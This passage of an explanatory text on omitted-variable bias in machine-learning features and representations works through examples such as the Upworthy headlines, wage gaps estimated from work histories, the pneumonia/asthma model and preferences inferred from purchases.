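The headline data come closest to supporting a causal claim because Upworthy assigned headlines to visitors at random. If one headline reliably gets more clicks than another for the same article, the wording caused the difference. But the two versions usually differ in several ways. Headlines that mention shock may also be more specific or promise a video, and the regression can control for these differences only if they are among its 20 descriptions. To find out whether shock itself matters, an editor would have to write and test pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention shock.

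The judges may not have responded to grooming itself either. A tidy appearance in a mug shot may go together with having a home, a job or a family that can post bail, and judges may learn about these in other ways. Altering artificial faces shows only what the network responds to, so it can't establish whether a judge would have decided differently if the same defendant had been better groomed.

Researchers can deal with some competing explanations while selecting features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends Movva's method to account for variables that the researcher chooses, such as the period a speech comes from. Suppose that the party in opposition mentions the national debt in 30% of its speeches and the governing party in 10%. If each party governs for half the period and both give equally many speeches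 throughout, each mentions the debt in 20% of its speeches overall, so the feature seems useless for distinguishing the parties. Selecting features separately for each half reveals the difference. But this works only for factors that the researcher has thought to list.

### Describing failures and noticing unknown cues

Features can also help explain a network's own mistakes. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) uses features from a second network, trained to give the same answer when an image's pixels change slightly. Features from such robust networks tend to be easier for people to recognise. The method looks for features whose presence or absence coincides with unusually many errors by the first network, then shows people images that illustrate each feature.

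This is reuse, since features learned for one purpose describe the failures of a different network, and nobody has to label visual attributes first. Tests on ImageNet found important types of failure, and the images helped people understand the features. But a feature that accompanies errors doesn't necessarily cause them. Suppose a network often fails on pictures of dogs in the dark, and the second network has a feature for streetlights but none for darkness. An engineer who collected more pictures with streetlights would be solving the wrong problem.

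All these methods rely on someone recognising a factor when they see it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added artificial cues to training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on these cues. They then tried three kinds of explanation: highlighting important pixels, scoring the influence of chosen concepts, and listing the most relevant training examples. They assessed the explanations with numerical measures and a study whose participants did not know what the cue was.

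The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially if the cue, such as a blurred background, was hard to see as a separate thing. Pixel highlighting also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it did not.

Snow was an easy factor to find in Ribeiro's study of huskies and wolves, where nearly all the students noticed it. It is easy to see and has a familiar name, and many of the students had thought of it before seeing any explanation. A blurred background is harder to identify, because a map that highlights the background looks much the same whether the network uses the blur or the objects in the background. Concept scores don't help if the user has to supply the concept. A dictionary learned without labels could include an entry for blur without anyone asking for it, but someone would still have to compare sharp and blurred examples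 to name it correctly.

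## Factors that the features or the data do not contain

A blurred background is visible in the pictures, so someone who looks for it can find it. Other factors have no feature in the library, and some do not appear in the data at all. Suppose that a researcher estimates household income from street photographs, using a library that counts cars, garages and trees. The table shows how to use tests on new streets to determine whether a factor is in the library's features, only in the photographs, or in neither.

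| Where the factor is | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| In the library | number of cars | Predictions get worse when the researcher removes the feature and fits the model again. |
| In the photographs but not in the library | condition of the roofs | A model trained directly on the photographs beats every model that uses only the library. |
| Not in the data | residents' savings | No model of the photographs helps. Predictions improve only when the researcher collects new data. |

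These tests can mislead. Removing the car count may make little difference if the garage count is nearly as good a stand-in. A linear probe can also predict poorly even when the library contains all the necessary information, so the researcher should try a flexible model on the same features before concluding that a feature is missing.

Suppose that guessing the average income for every street gives an error of 100, a linear probe on the library 60, a flexible model on the library 55, and a model trained on the photographs 40. Five points of the probe's error come from its linear form. Another 15 come from information that is in the photographs but not in the library, perhaps because the network dropped it during training, as in the toy example of Yang and colleagues. The remaining 40 could come from savings, from chance, or from a photograph model that had too little data. We can't tell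 which from the photographs, because streets that look alike have different incomes.

### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use the word completeness for the share of predictable variation that a model captures:

(error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest possible error).

The lowest possible error is the error of the best rule that uses the same inputs. If the inputs are the photographs and the lowest possible error is 40, the library in the example is (100 − 55)/(100 − 40) = 75% complete, although it removes only 45% of the total error.

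Accuracy alone can't show whether the features or the data lack relevant factors, because some outcomes are much more predictable than others. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success for predicting stock movements from past returns, but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth.

One way to estimate the lowest possible error for a set of inputs is to make a table with a row for each combination of them and predict the average outcome in each row. In tests that used this estimate, the best model of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete, so a better theory could predict much more accurately from the same inputs. Cumulative prospect theory, a well-known model of how people value gambles, was 95% complete, although its predictions still had a mean squared error of 67.38. Reducing that error much further would require new inputs,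 such as facts about the person choosing.

The table method needs many observations in each row, so it cannot be used for photographs, because no two are the same. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes the common substitute of treating a flexible machine-learning model's error as the lowest possible. This can make a library look more complete than it is, because a better model or more data might lower the error further.

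For example, the MOSAIKS satellite features explained about 67% of the variation on average over seven outcomes, and networks trained directly on the images explained 4 percentage points more. By this rough standard, the features are about 94% complete. Most of what they fail to explain is therefore either absent from the images or too hard for those networks to extract.

A model can also score high because it is flexible. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well a model can fit artificial data sets. A probe on a library with 100,000 entries may be nearly complete partly because it could fit almost any data set.

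### Credit that belongs to something else

A missing factor causes a different problem when people interpret the weights. Suppose that the outcome is exactly

y = 2 × cars + 3 × u,

where u is a factor that no feature captures, and that u rises by 0.5 on average for each additional car. Four invented streets show what happens.

| Street | Cars | u | y | Prediction from cars alone | Actual minus predicted |
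|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 18 | 21 | −3 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 24 | 21 | +3 |

A regression on both cars and u recovers the weights 2 and 3. A regression on cars alone gives a slope of (21 − 7)/(6 − 2) = 3.5. Each additional car contributes 2 and comes with an average increase of 0.5 in u, which contributes another 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 that the regression wrongly attributes to the car detector.

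Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It occurs when the missing factor affects the outcome and is correlated with a feature in the model. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias, since a million such streets would still give a slope of 3.5.

A slope of 3.5 is best for predicting y on similar streets. But if a city added one parked car to a street without changing u, y would rise by only 2. The model also fails where u doesn't rise with the number of cars. In a town where u is 2 on every street, a street with six cars has a y of 18, but the model predicts 21.

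Tests of prediction can find only the part of a missing factor that the library doesn't already predict. If the photographs show u, a model trained on them can remove the errors of 3, which reveals that the library lacks something. But if u were exactly half the number of cars on every street, the regression on cars alone would make no errors and be 100% complete, and its slope would still be 3.5.

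### How large the bias could be

Researchers who suspect a hidden factor can work out how far it might have moved their result. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derived limits for a wide range of models. When the feature of interest has a straight-line effect, the bias is at most

√(R_Y × R_D / (1 − R_D)) × S.

R_Y is the share of the outcome's unexplained variation that the hidden factor would explain. R_D is the share of the feature's variation that the hidden factor would explain, after allowing for the other recorded variables. S is the square root of the ratio of the outcome's unexplained variance to the feature's.

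On the four streets, u explains all the remaining variation in y and half the variation in cars. S is √(9/4) = 1.5, so the limit is √(1 × 0.5/0.5) × 1.5 = 1.5, which equals the bias.

In a real study, researchers can estimate S but must judge the two shares. Someone who thought u explained at most 20% in each case would get a limit of 0.34 and wrongly conclude that the effect of a car lay between 3.16 and 3.84. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest judging the hidden factor's strength by comparing it with recorded factors, but this works badly if the hidden factor is much stronger than any of them.

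A strong hidden factor doesn't always cause bias. In one example, the hidden factor U is distributed symmetrically around zero, the feature equals U², and the outcome is a multiple of the feature plus U. U completely determines the feature, but leaving U out causes no bias because U and U² are uncorrelated.

### Work histories and the wage gap

A learned representation can lose a factor that was in the original data. Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024) studied this for the wage gap between women and men in the United States in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*. They asked how much of the gap remains between women and men with the same work history (their occupation in each year). There are too many possible histories to compare directly, so economists usually summarise them by years of experience and a broad category for the current job.

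An invented group of 200 managers shows how a summary can go wrong.

| Managers who used to be | Men | Women | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 80 | 20 | $60 |
| Bookkeepers | 20 | 80 | $40 |

Women and men with the same history earn the same. But the men average $56 and the women $44, and if the representation records only that everyone is a manager, the $12 difference seems to have no explanation.

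Vafa and colleagues derived a formula for this bias. Leaving aside its sign, the bias is

E[(μ_A(λ(X)) − μ_A(X)) × (α_A(λ(X)) − α_A(X))].

X is the full history, λ(X) is its representation, A is the person's gender, and E is the average over everyone. μ is the expected wage, or in the study its logarithm. The first bracket is the error in the expected wage from using the representation instead of the history. The second bracket is the corresponding error in α, a weight based on the odds that someone with that history is a woman. α is zero for women, and for men it is minus those odds divided by the share of women in the sample.

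In the example, the odds are 20/80 for former engineers and 80/20 for former bookkeepers, but the representation gives odds of 1 for all managers. Half the sample are women, so the division doubles each of these odds. For each male former engineer, the product is (56 − 60) × (−2 + 0.5) = 6. For each male former bookkeeper, it is (56 − 40) × (−2 + 8) = 96. The average over all 200 people is (80 × 6 + 20 × 96)/200 = 12, which is the false gap.

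The bias disappears if the representation captures either the wages or the odds accurately for every history, or if its errors in the two are unrelated. Training a representation only to predict wages is therefore risky, because it may discard a factor that affects wages only slightly but is closely tied to gender. Researchers can't compute the bias and subtract it, because that would require knowing the expected wage for every full history.

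Vafa's team trained the representation to reduce both errors. They started with CAREER, a network pretrained on about 24 million resumes to predict a person's next job, and trained three versions of it further on a long-running household survey. One version learned to predict wage and gender together, another alternated between them, and the third learned how women's and men's wages differ for a given job history. In simulations with a known wage gap, all three estimated the gap more accurately than a version trained only on wages.

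| Adjustment | Women's wages as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Usual summaries of work history | 88.6% |
| Full history, wage and gender together | 90.7% |
| Full history, alternating | 90.4% |
| Full history, wage difference | 93.4% |

The unexplained gap fell from 11.4% with the summaries to between 6.6% and 9.6% with the full history. The choice of training method changes the estimate by up to 3 percentage points, while the reported standard errors are about 0.1. Those standard errors leave out the uncertainty from training the network, so the size of the gap is less certain than they suggest.

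One group that the summaries had hidden was managers who used to be computer scientists or engineering technicians. They were 83% male and earned more than other managers. They may have different skills, but they may also be engineering managers now, a job for which the survey has no category. In that case, their job history is a proxy for a fact about their current job that the survey didn't record.

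The study also shows that a model trained on the raw data can miss a factor that the summaries omit. A regression on the summaries, with detailed job codes added, explained 45.5% of the variation in wages. CAREER explained 46.2% without pretraining on resumes and 51.5% with it. A researcher without the resumes could have concluded that the rest of the work history hardly mattered. Two of the remedies lowered the share explained, to 46.8% and 50.3%, so a researcher who chose the representation that best predicts wages would have rejected them.

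### Learned representations as controls

The same problem arises when researchers estimate the effect of price. Suppose a cardigan's price varies by colour, and only the photograph shows the colour. The researchers then need to control for a representation of the photograph to separate the effect of price from that of colour.

Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, show that the bias is at most the product of two errors. Roughly, one is the representation's error about sales, and the other is its error about how prices vary between products. A representation that keeps everything relevant to price can therefore give the right answer even if it predicts sales badly. They recommend using part of the data to choose one representation for sales and another for price, then using both as controls in the rest of the data.

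One study of 186,335 weekly price changes for clothing and shoes on Amazon gauged what its best representation might still lack by removing information that it did contain and measuring the effect. A 1% price rise lowered an index based on sales rank by 1.14% to 1.17%, whether the representation used text, images, a table of attributes or any combination of these. Removing the images and attributes from a fully trained version changed little. This removed information had explained less than 0.2% of the remaining variation in sales and about 2% on the corresponding measure for price. Missing information would have to account for about 13% of both to overturn the conclusion that sales fall by a larger percentage than the price rises.

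This is reassuring about colour and fabric, but less so about events. A promotion that cuts the price and advertises the product in the same week could have a much larger effect than anything in a photograph, and none of these sources would include it. The comparison also gave a usable figure in only one of the three versions of the analysis, because the text alone did slightly better than the full set on the measure for price in the other two.

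### Adding a recorded factor to a finished network

If a separate table records the missing factor, researchers can put it back into the model. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, do this for images. They assume that the outcome is the sum of an effect f_X of the image X and an effect f_Z of other facts Z, such as age or sex. A network that sees only the image then learns

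f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X],

which is the image's own effect plus the part of the other effect that one can guess from the image. For example, a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans may give every male-looking brain a higher risk, because misuse is more common among men for social reasons.

Their method keeps the trained network fixed and refits only its last layer, with the recorded facts as extra inputs, on data the network has not seen. This is like adding u to the regression on cars, and it would work equally well for a probe on a feature library. Training all the layers at once works less well, because a large network can absorb the effect of age into its image features.

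To test the method, Pfeuffer and colleagues resampled brain scans from the UK Biobank so that heavy drinking was strongly linked to age in the training data. On test data without that link, the ordinary network's AUC fell from about 0.70 to 0.62, and controlling for age recovered most of the loss. Methods that remove age from a trained network's features or predictions recovered only a small part. They can also remove too much, because if ageing changes the brain in ways that raise the risk of a disease, deleting everything related to age deletes that effect too.

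The method can't correct for a factor that nobody measured, and it removes only part of the bias if the measurements are noisy. It also can't separate the two effects if the recorded fact is fully visible in the image, as when a doctor has marked a suspicious patch of skin.

### Language models on unfamiliar text

With text, a factor may be missing because it lies outside the text, such as a fact about the writer, or because the model's representation lost something that a human reader would notice. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, make this distinction for models that move from one kind of text to another. The usual correction gives more weight to training texts that resemble the new ones, but it can only use resemblances that the representation contains. They add an allowance for the rest:

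worst-case loss = estimated loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The data determine σ and ν. The other three numbers describe how strong the omitted factors are, so the user has to assume values for them.

A test of this used GPT-4.1's answers to competition mathematics problems, some of which other researchers had altered. The usual correction gave overly optimistic estimates for the altered problems. When only surface details had changed, the omitted factors seemed about equally strong whichever model supplied the representation. When the underlying logic had changed, the omitted factors were stronger and their strength varied by model. They were weakest with GPT-4.1's own representation.

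Comparing models in this way can suggest whether a factor is missing from the text or was lost in the representation. A factor missing from the text should affect all the models alike, while one lost in the representation should matter less for a model that represents the text better. The comparison is not conclusive, because all the models may lose the same factor.

Allowing for omitted factors can also improve training, if users don't assume those factors are too strong. Lin and colleagues trained models to judge emotional tone or detect hate speech. As they assumed stronger omitted factors, results on the new texts improved and then got worse. The best value of ρ × C_Y × C_D was about 0.8 for tone and 0.06 for hate speech. In the tone experiment, the training and test texts differed in their writers' intentions, which readers can't fully tell from the words.

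### The pneumonia model

Researchers can control for a factor only if they suspect that it exists. In the pneumonia case, they suspected a missing factor because asthma seemed to protect patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) lists 46 recorded facts about each patient, including age, blood tests and X-ray findings, but nothing about treatment. The missing factor was intensive care, where hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight away.

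The arithmetic is the same as for the four streets. Suppose asthma raises the risk of death by 2 percentage points, intensive care lowers it by 5, and asthma makes intensive care 80 percentage points more likely. A model that omits intensive care then gives asthma an effect of 2 − 5 × 0.8 = −2 percentage points.

A more powerful model of the same data would not have exposed the problem. In the 1990s, an earlier project trained neural networks to predict pneumonia deaths. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Its researchers assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, a network might have recommended sending them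 home.

The pattern was true of those hospitals, so tests on more of their patients would only have confirmed it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know what happens under normal care, whereas admission decisions change that care.

Caruana and colleagues could repair their model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. The data are little help in deciding how much it should raise the risk, because most of the asthmatic patients had received the extra care. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the team suspected a similar cause but wanted further investigation before changing anything.

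Missing measurements can also carry information. The model predicted a lower risk for patients without a recorded blood urea level, probably because doctors tend not to order that test for people who look healthy. The decision to skip the test partly reveals the doctor's impression of the patient, which is not in the data.

People noticed the asthma effect because it had the wrong sign. A slope of 3.5 instead of 2 for cars has the expected sign, so it would surprise nobody. If the feature were an unnamed activation, nobody would know which sign to expect.

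### Preferences inferred from choices

A hidden factor can also distort a model's inferences about what people want. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of a model that uses purchases to infer how much consumers like different drinks. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature.

Suppose someone chooses a cold drink over a hot one 90% of the time on warm days and 30% of the time on cool days, and half the days are warm. In a common choice model, the preference is the logarithm of the odds, which is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 on warm days and log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 on cool ones. Overall, the person chooses cold drinks 60% of the time, so a model fitted without the temperature estimates a preference of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. This makes the person seem nearly indifferent, although they clearly prefer cold drinks on warm days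 and hot drinks on cool ones.

Steinhardt describes this as moving the values of the options closer together. The model's estimates of the person's preferences may instead become less certain, or the model may attribute the effect of temperature to something else that varies with it. If the data include sunscreen purchases, for example, the model may treat buying sunscreen as a sign of a taste for cold drinks. All of these can happen at once, and the model may still predict sales well until the weather changes.

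Steinhardt is mainly concerned with AI systems that would learn human values from behaviour, where the inferred preference matters more than the prediction of the next purchase. Steinhardt proposes that an inferred preference should lead to good predictions in many situations, including ones that someone has deliberately changed, but admits that it is unclear how to train a model to meet this standard, because most of those situations never occur in the data. A commenter added that two things can be correlated in many situations without one causing the other, as with the eye colours of siblings.

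### Traces in the errors

An unrecorded factor sometimes leaves a pattern in a model's errors, and researchers can use that pattern if they have measured the factor elsewhere. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2024) describes two medical laboratories. Lab A records each patient's lifestyle, blood test and disease. Lab B records blood tests and genes, and its researchers want to predict disease from them, although nobody has measured genes and disease in the same patients.

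Both labs have the blood test, so their predictions should agree once each lab averages over what only it measures. Guo and colleagues prove that this requirement alone leaves many possible answers. But genes still affect disease in Lab A's patients, so they influence its errors. Suppose that

disease score = lifestyle + blood × genes,

and that the genetic value is −1 for two thirds of people and 2 for the rest, which averages to 0. Lab A's best prediction is then the lifestyle value alone. For patients with a blood value of 1, the errors are −1, −1 and 2 in equal shares, and the average of their cubes is (−1 − 1 + 8)/3 = 2. For patients with a blood value of 3, the errors are three times as large, and the average of their cubes is 54. The ratio is 27, or 3³, so the genes must matter three times as much when the blood value is 3. Lab B can calculate from its own records that the genetic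 values have an average cube of 2, and use this to work out the size of their effect.

Guo's team presents the method as a proof of concept. It assumes that the causes are independent of one another, that the remaining noise is symmetric, and that the unrecorded factor has a lopsided distribution, as the genes do here. On the four streets with cars, errors of −3 and +3 are equally common at both car counts. The average of their cubes is therefore zero, so this method would not detect u.
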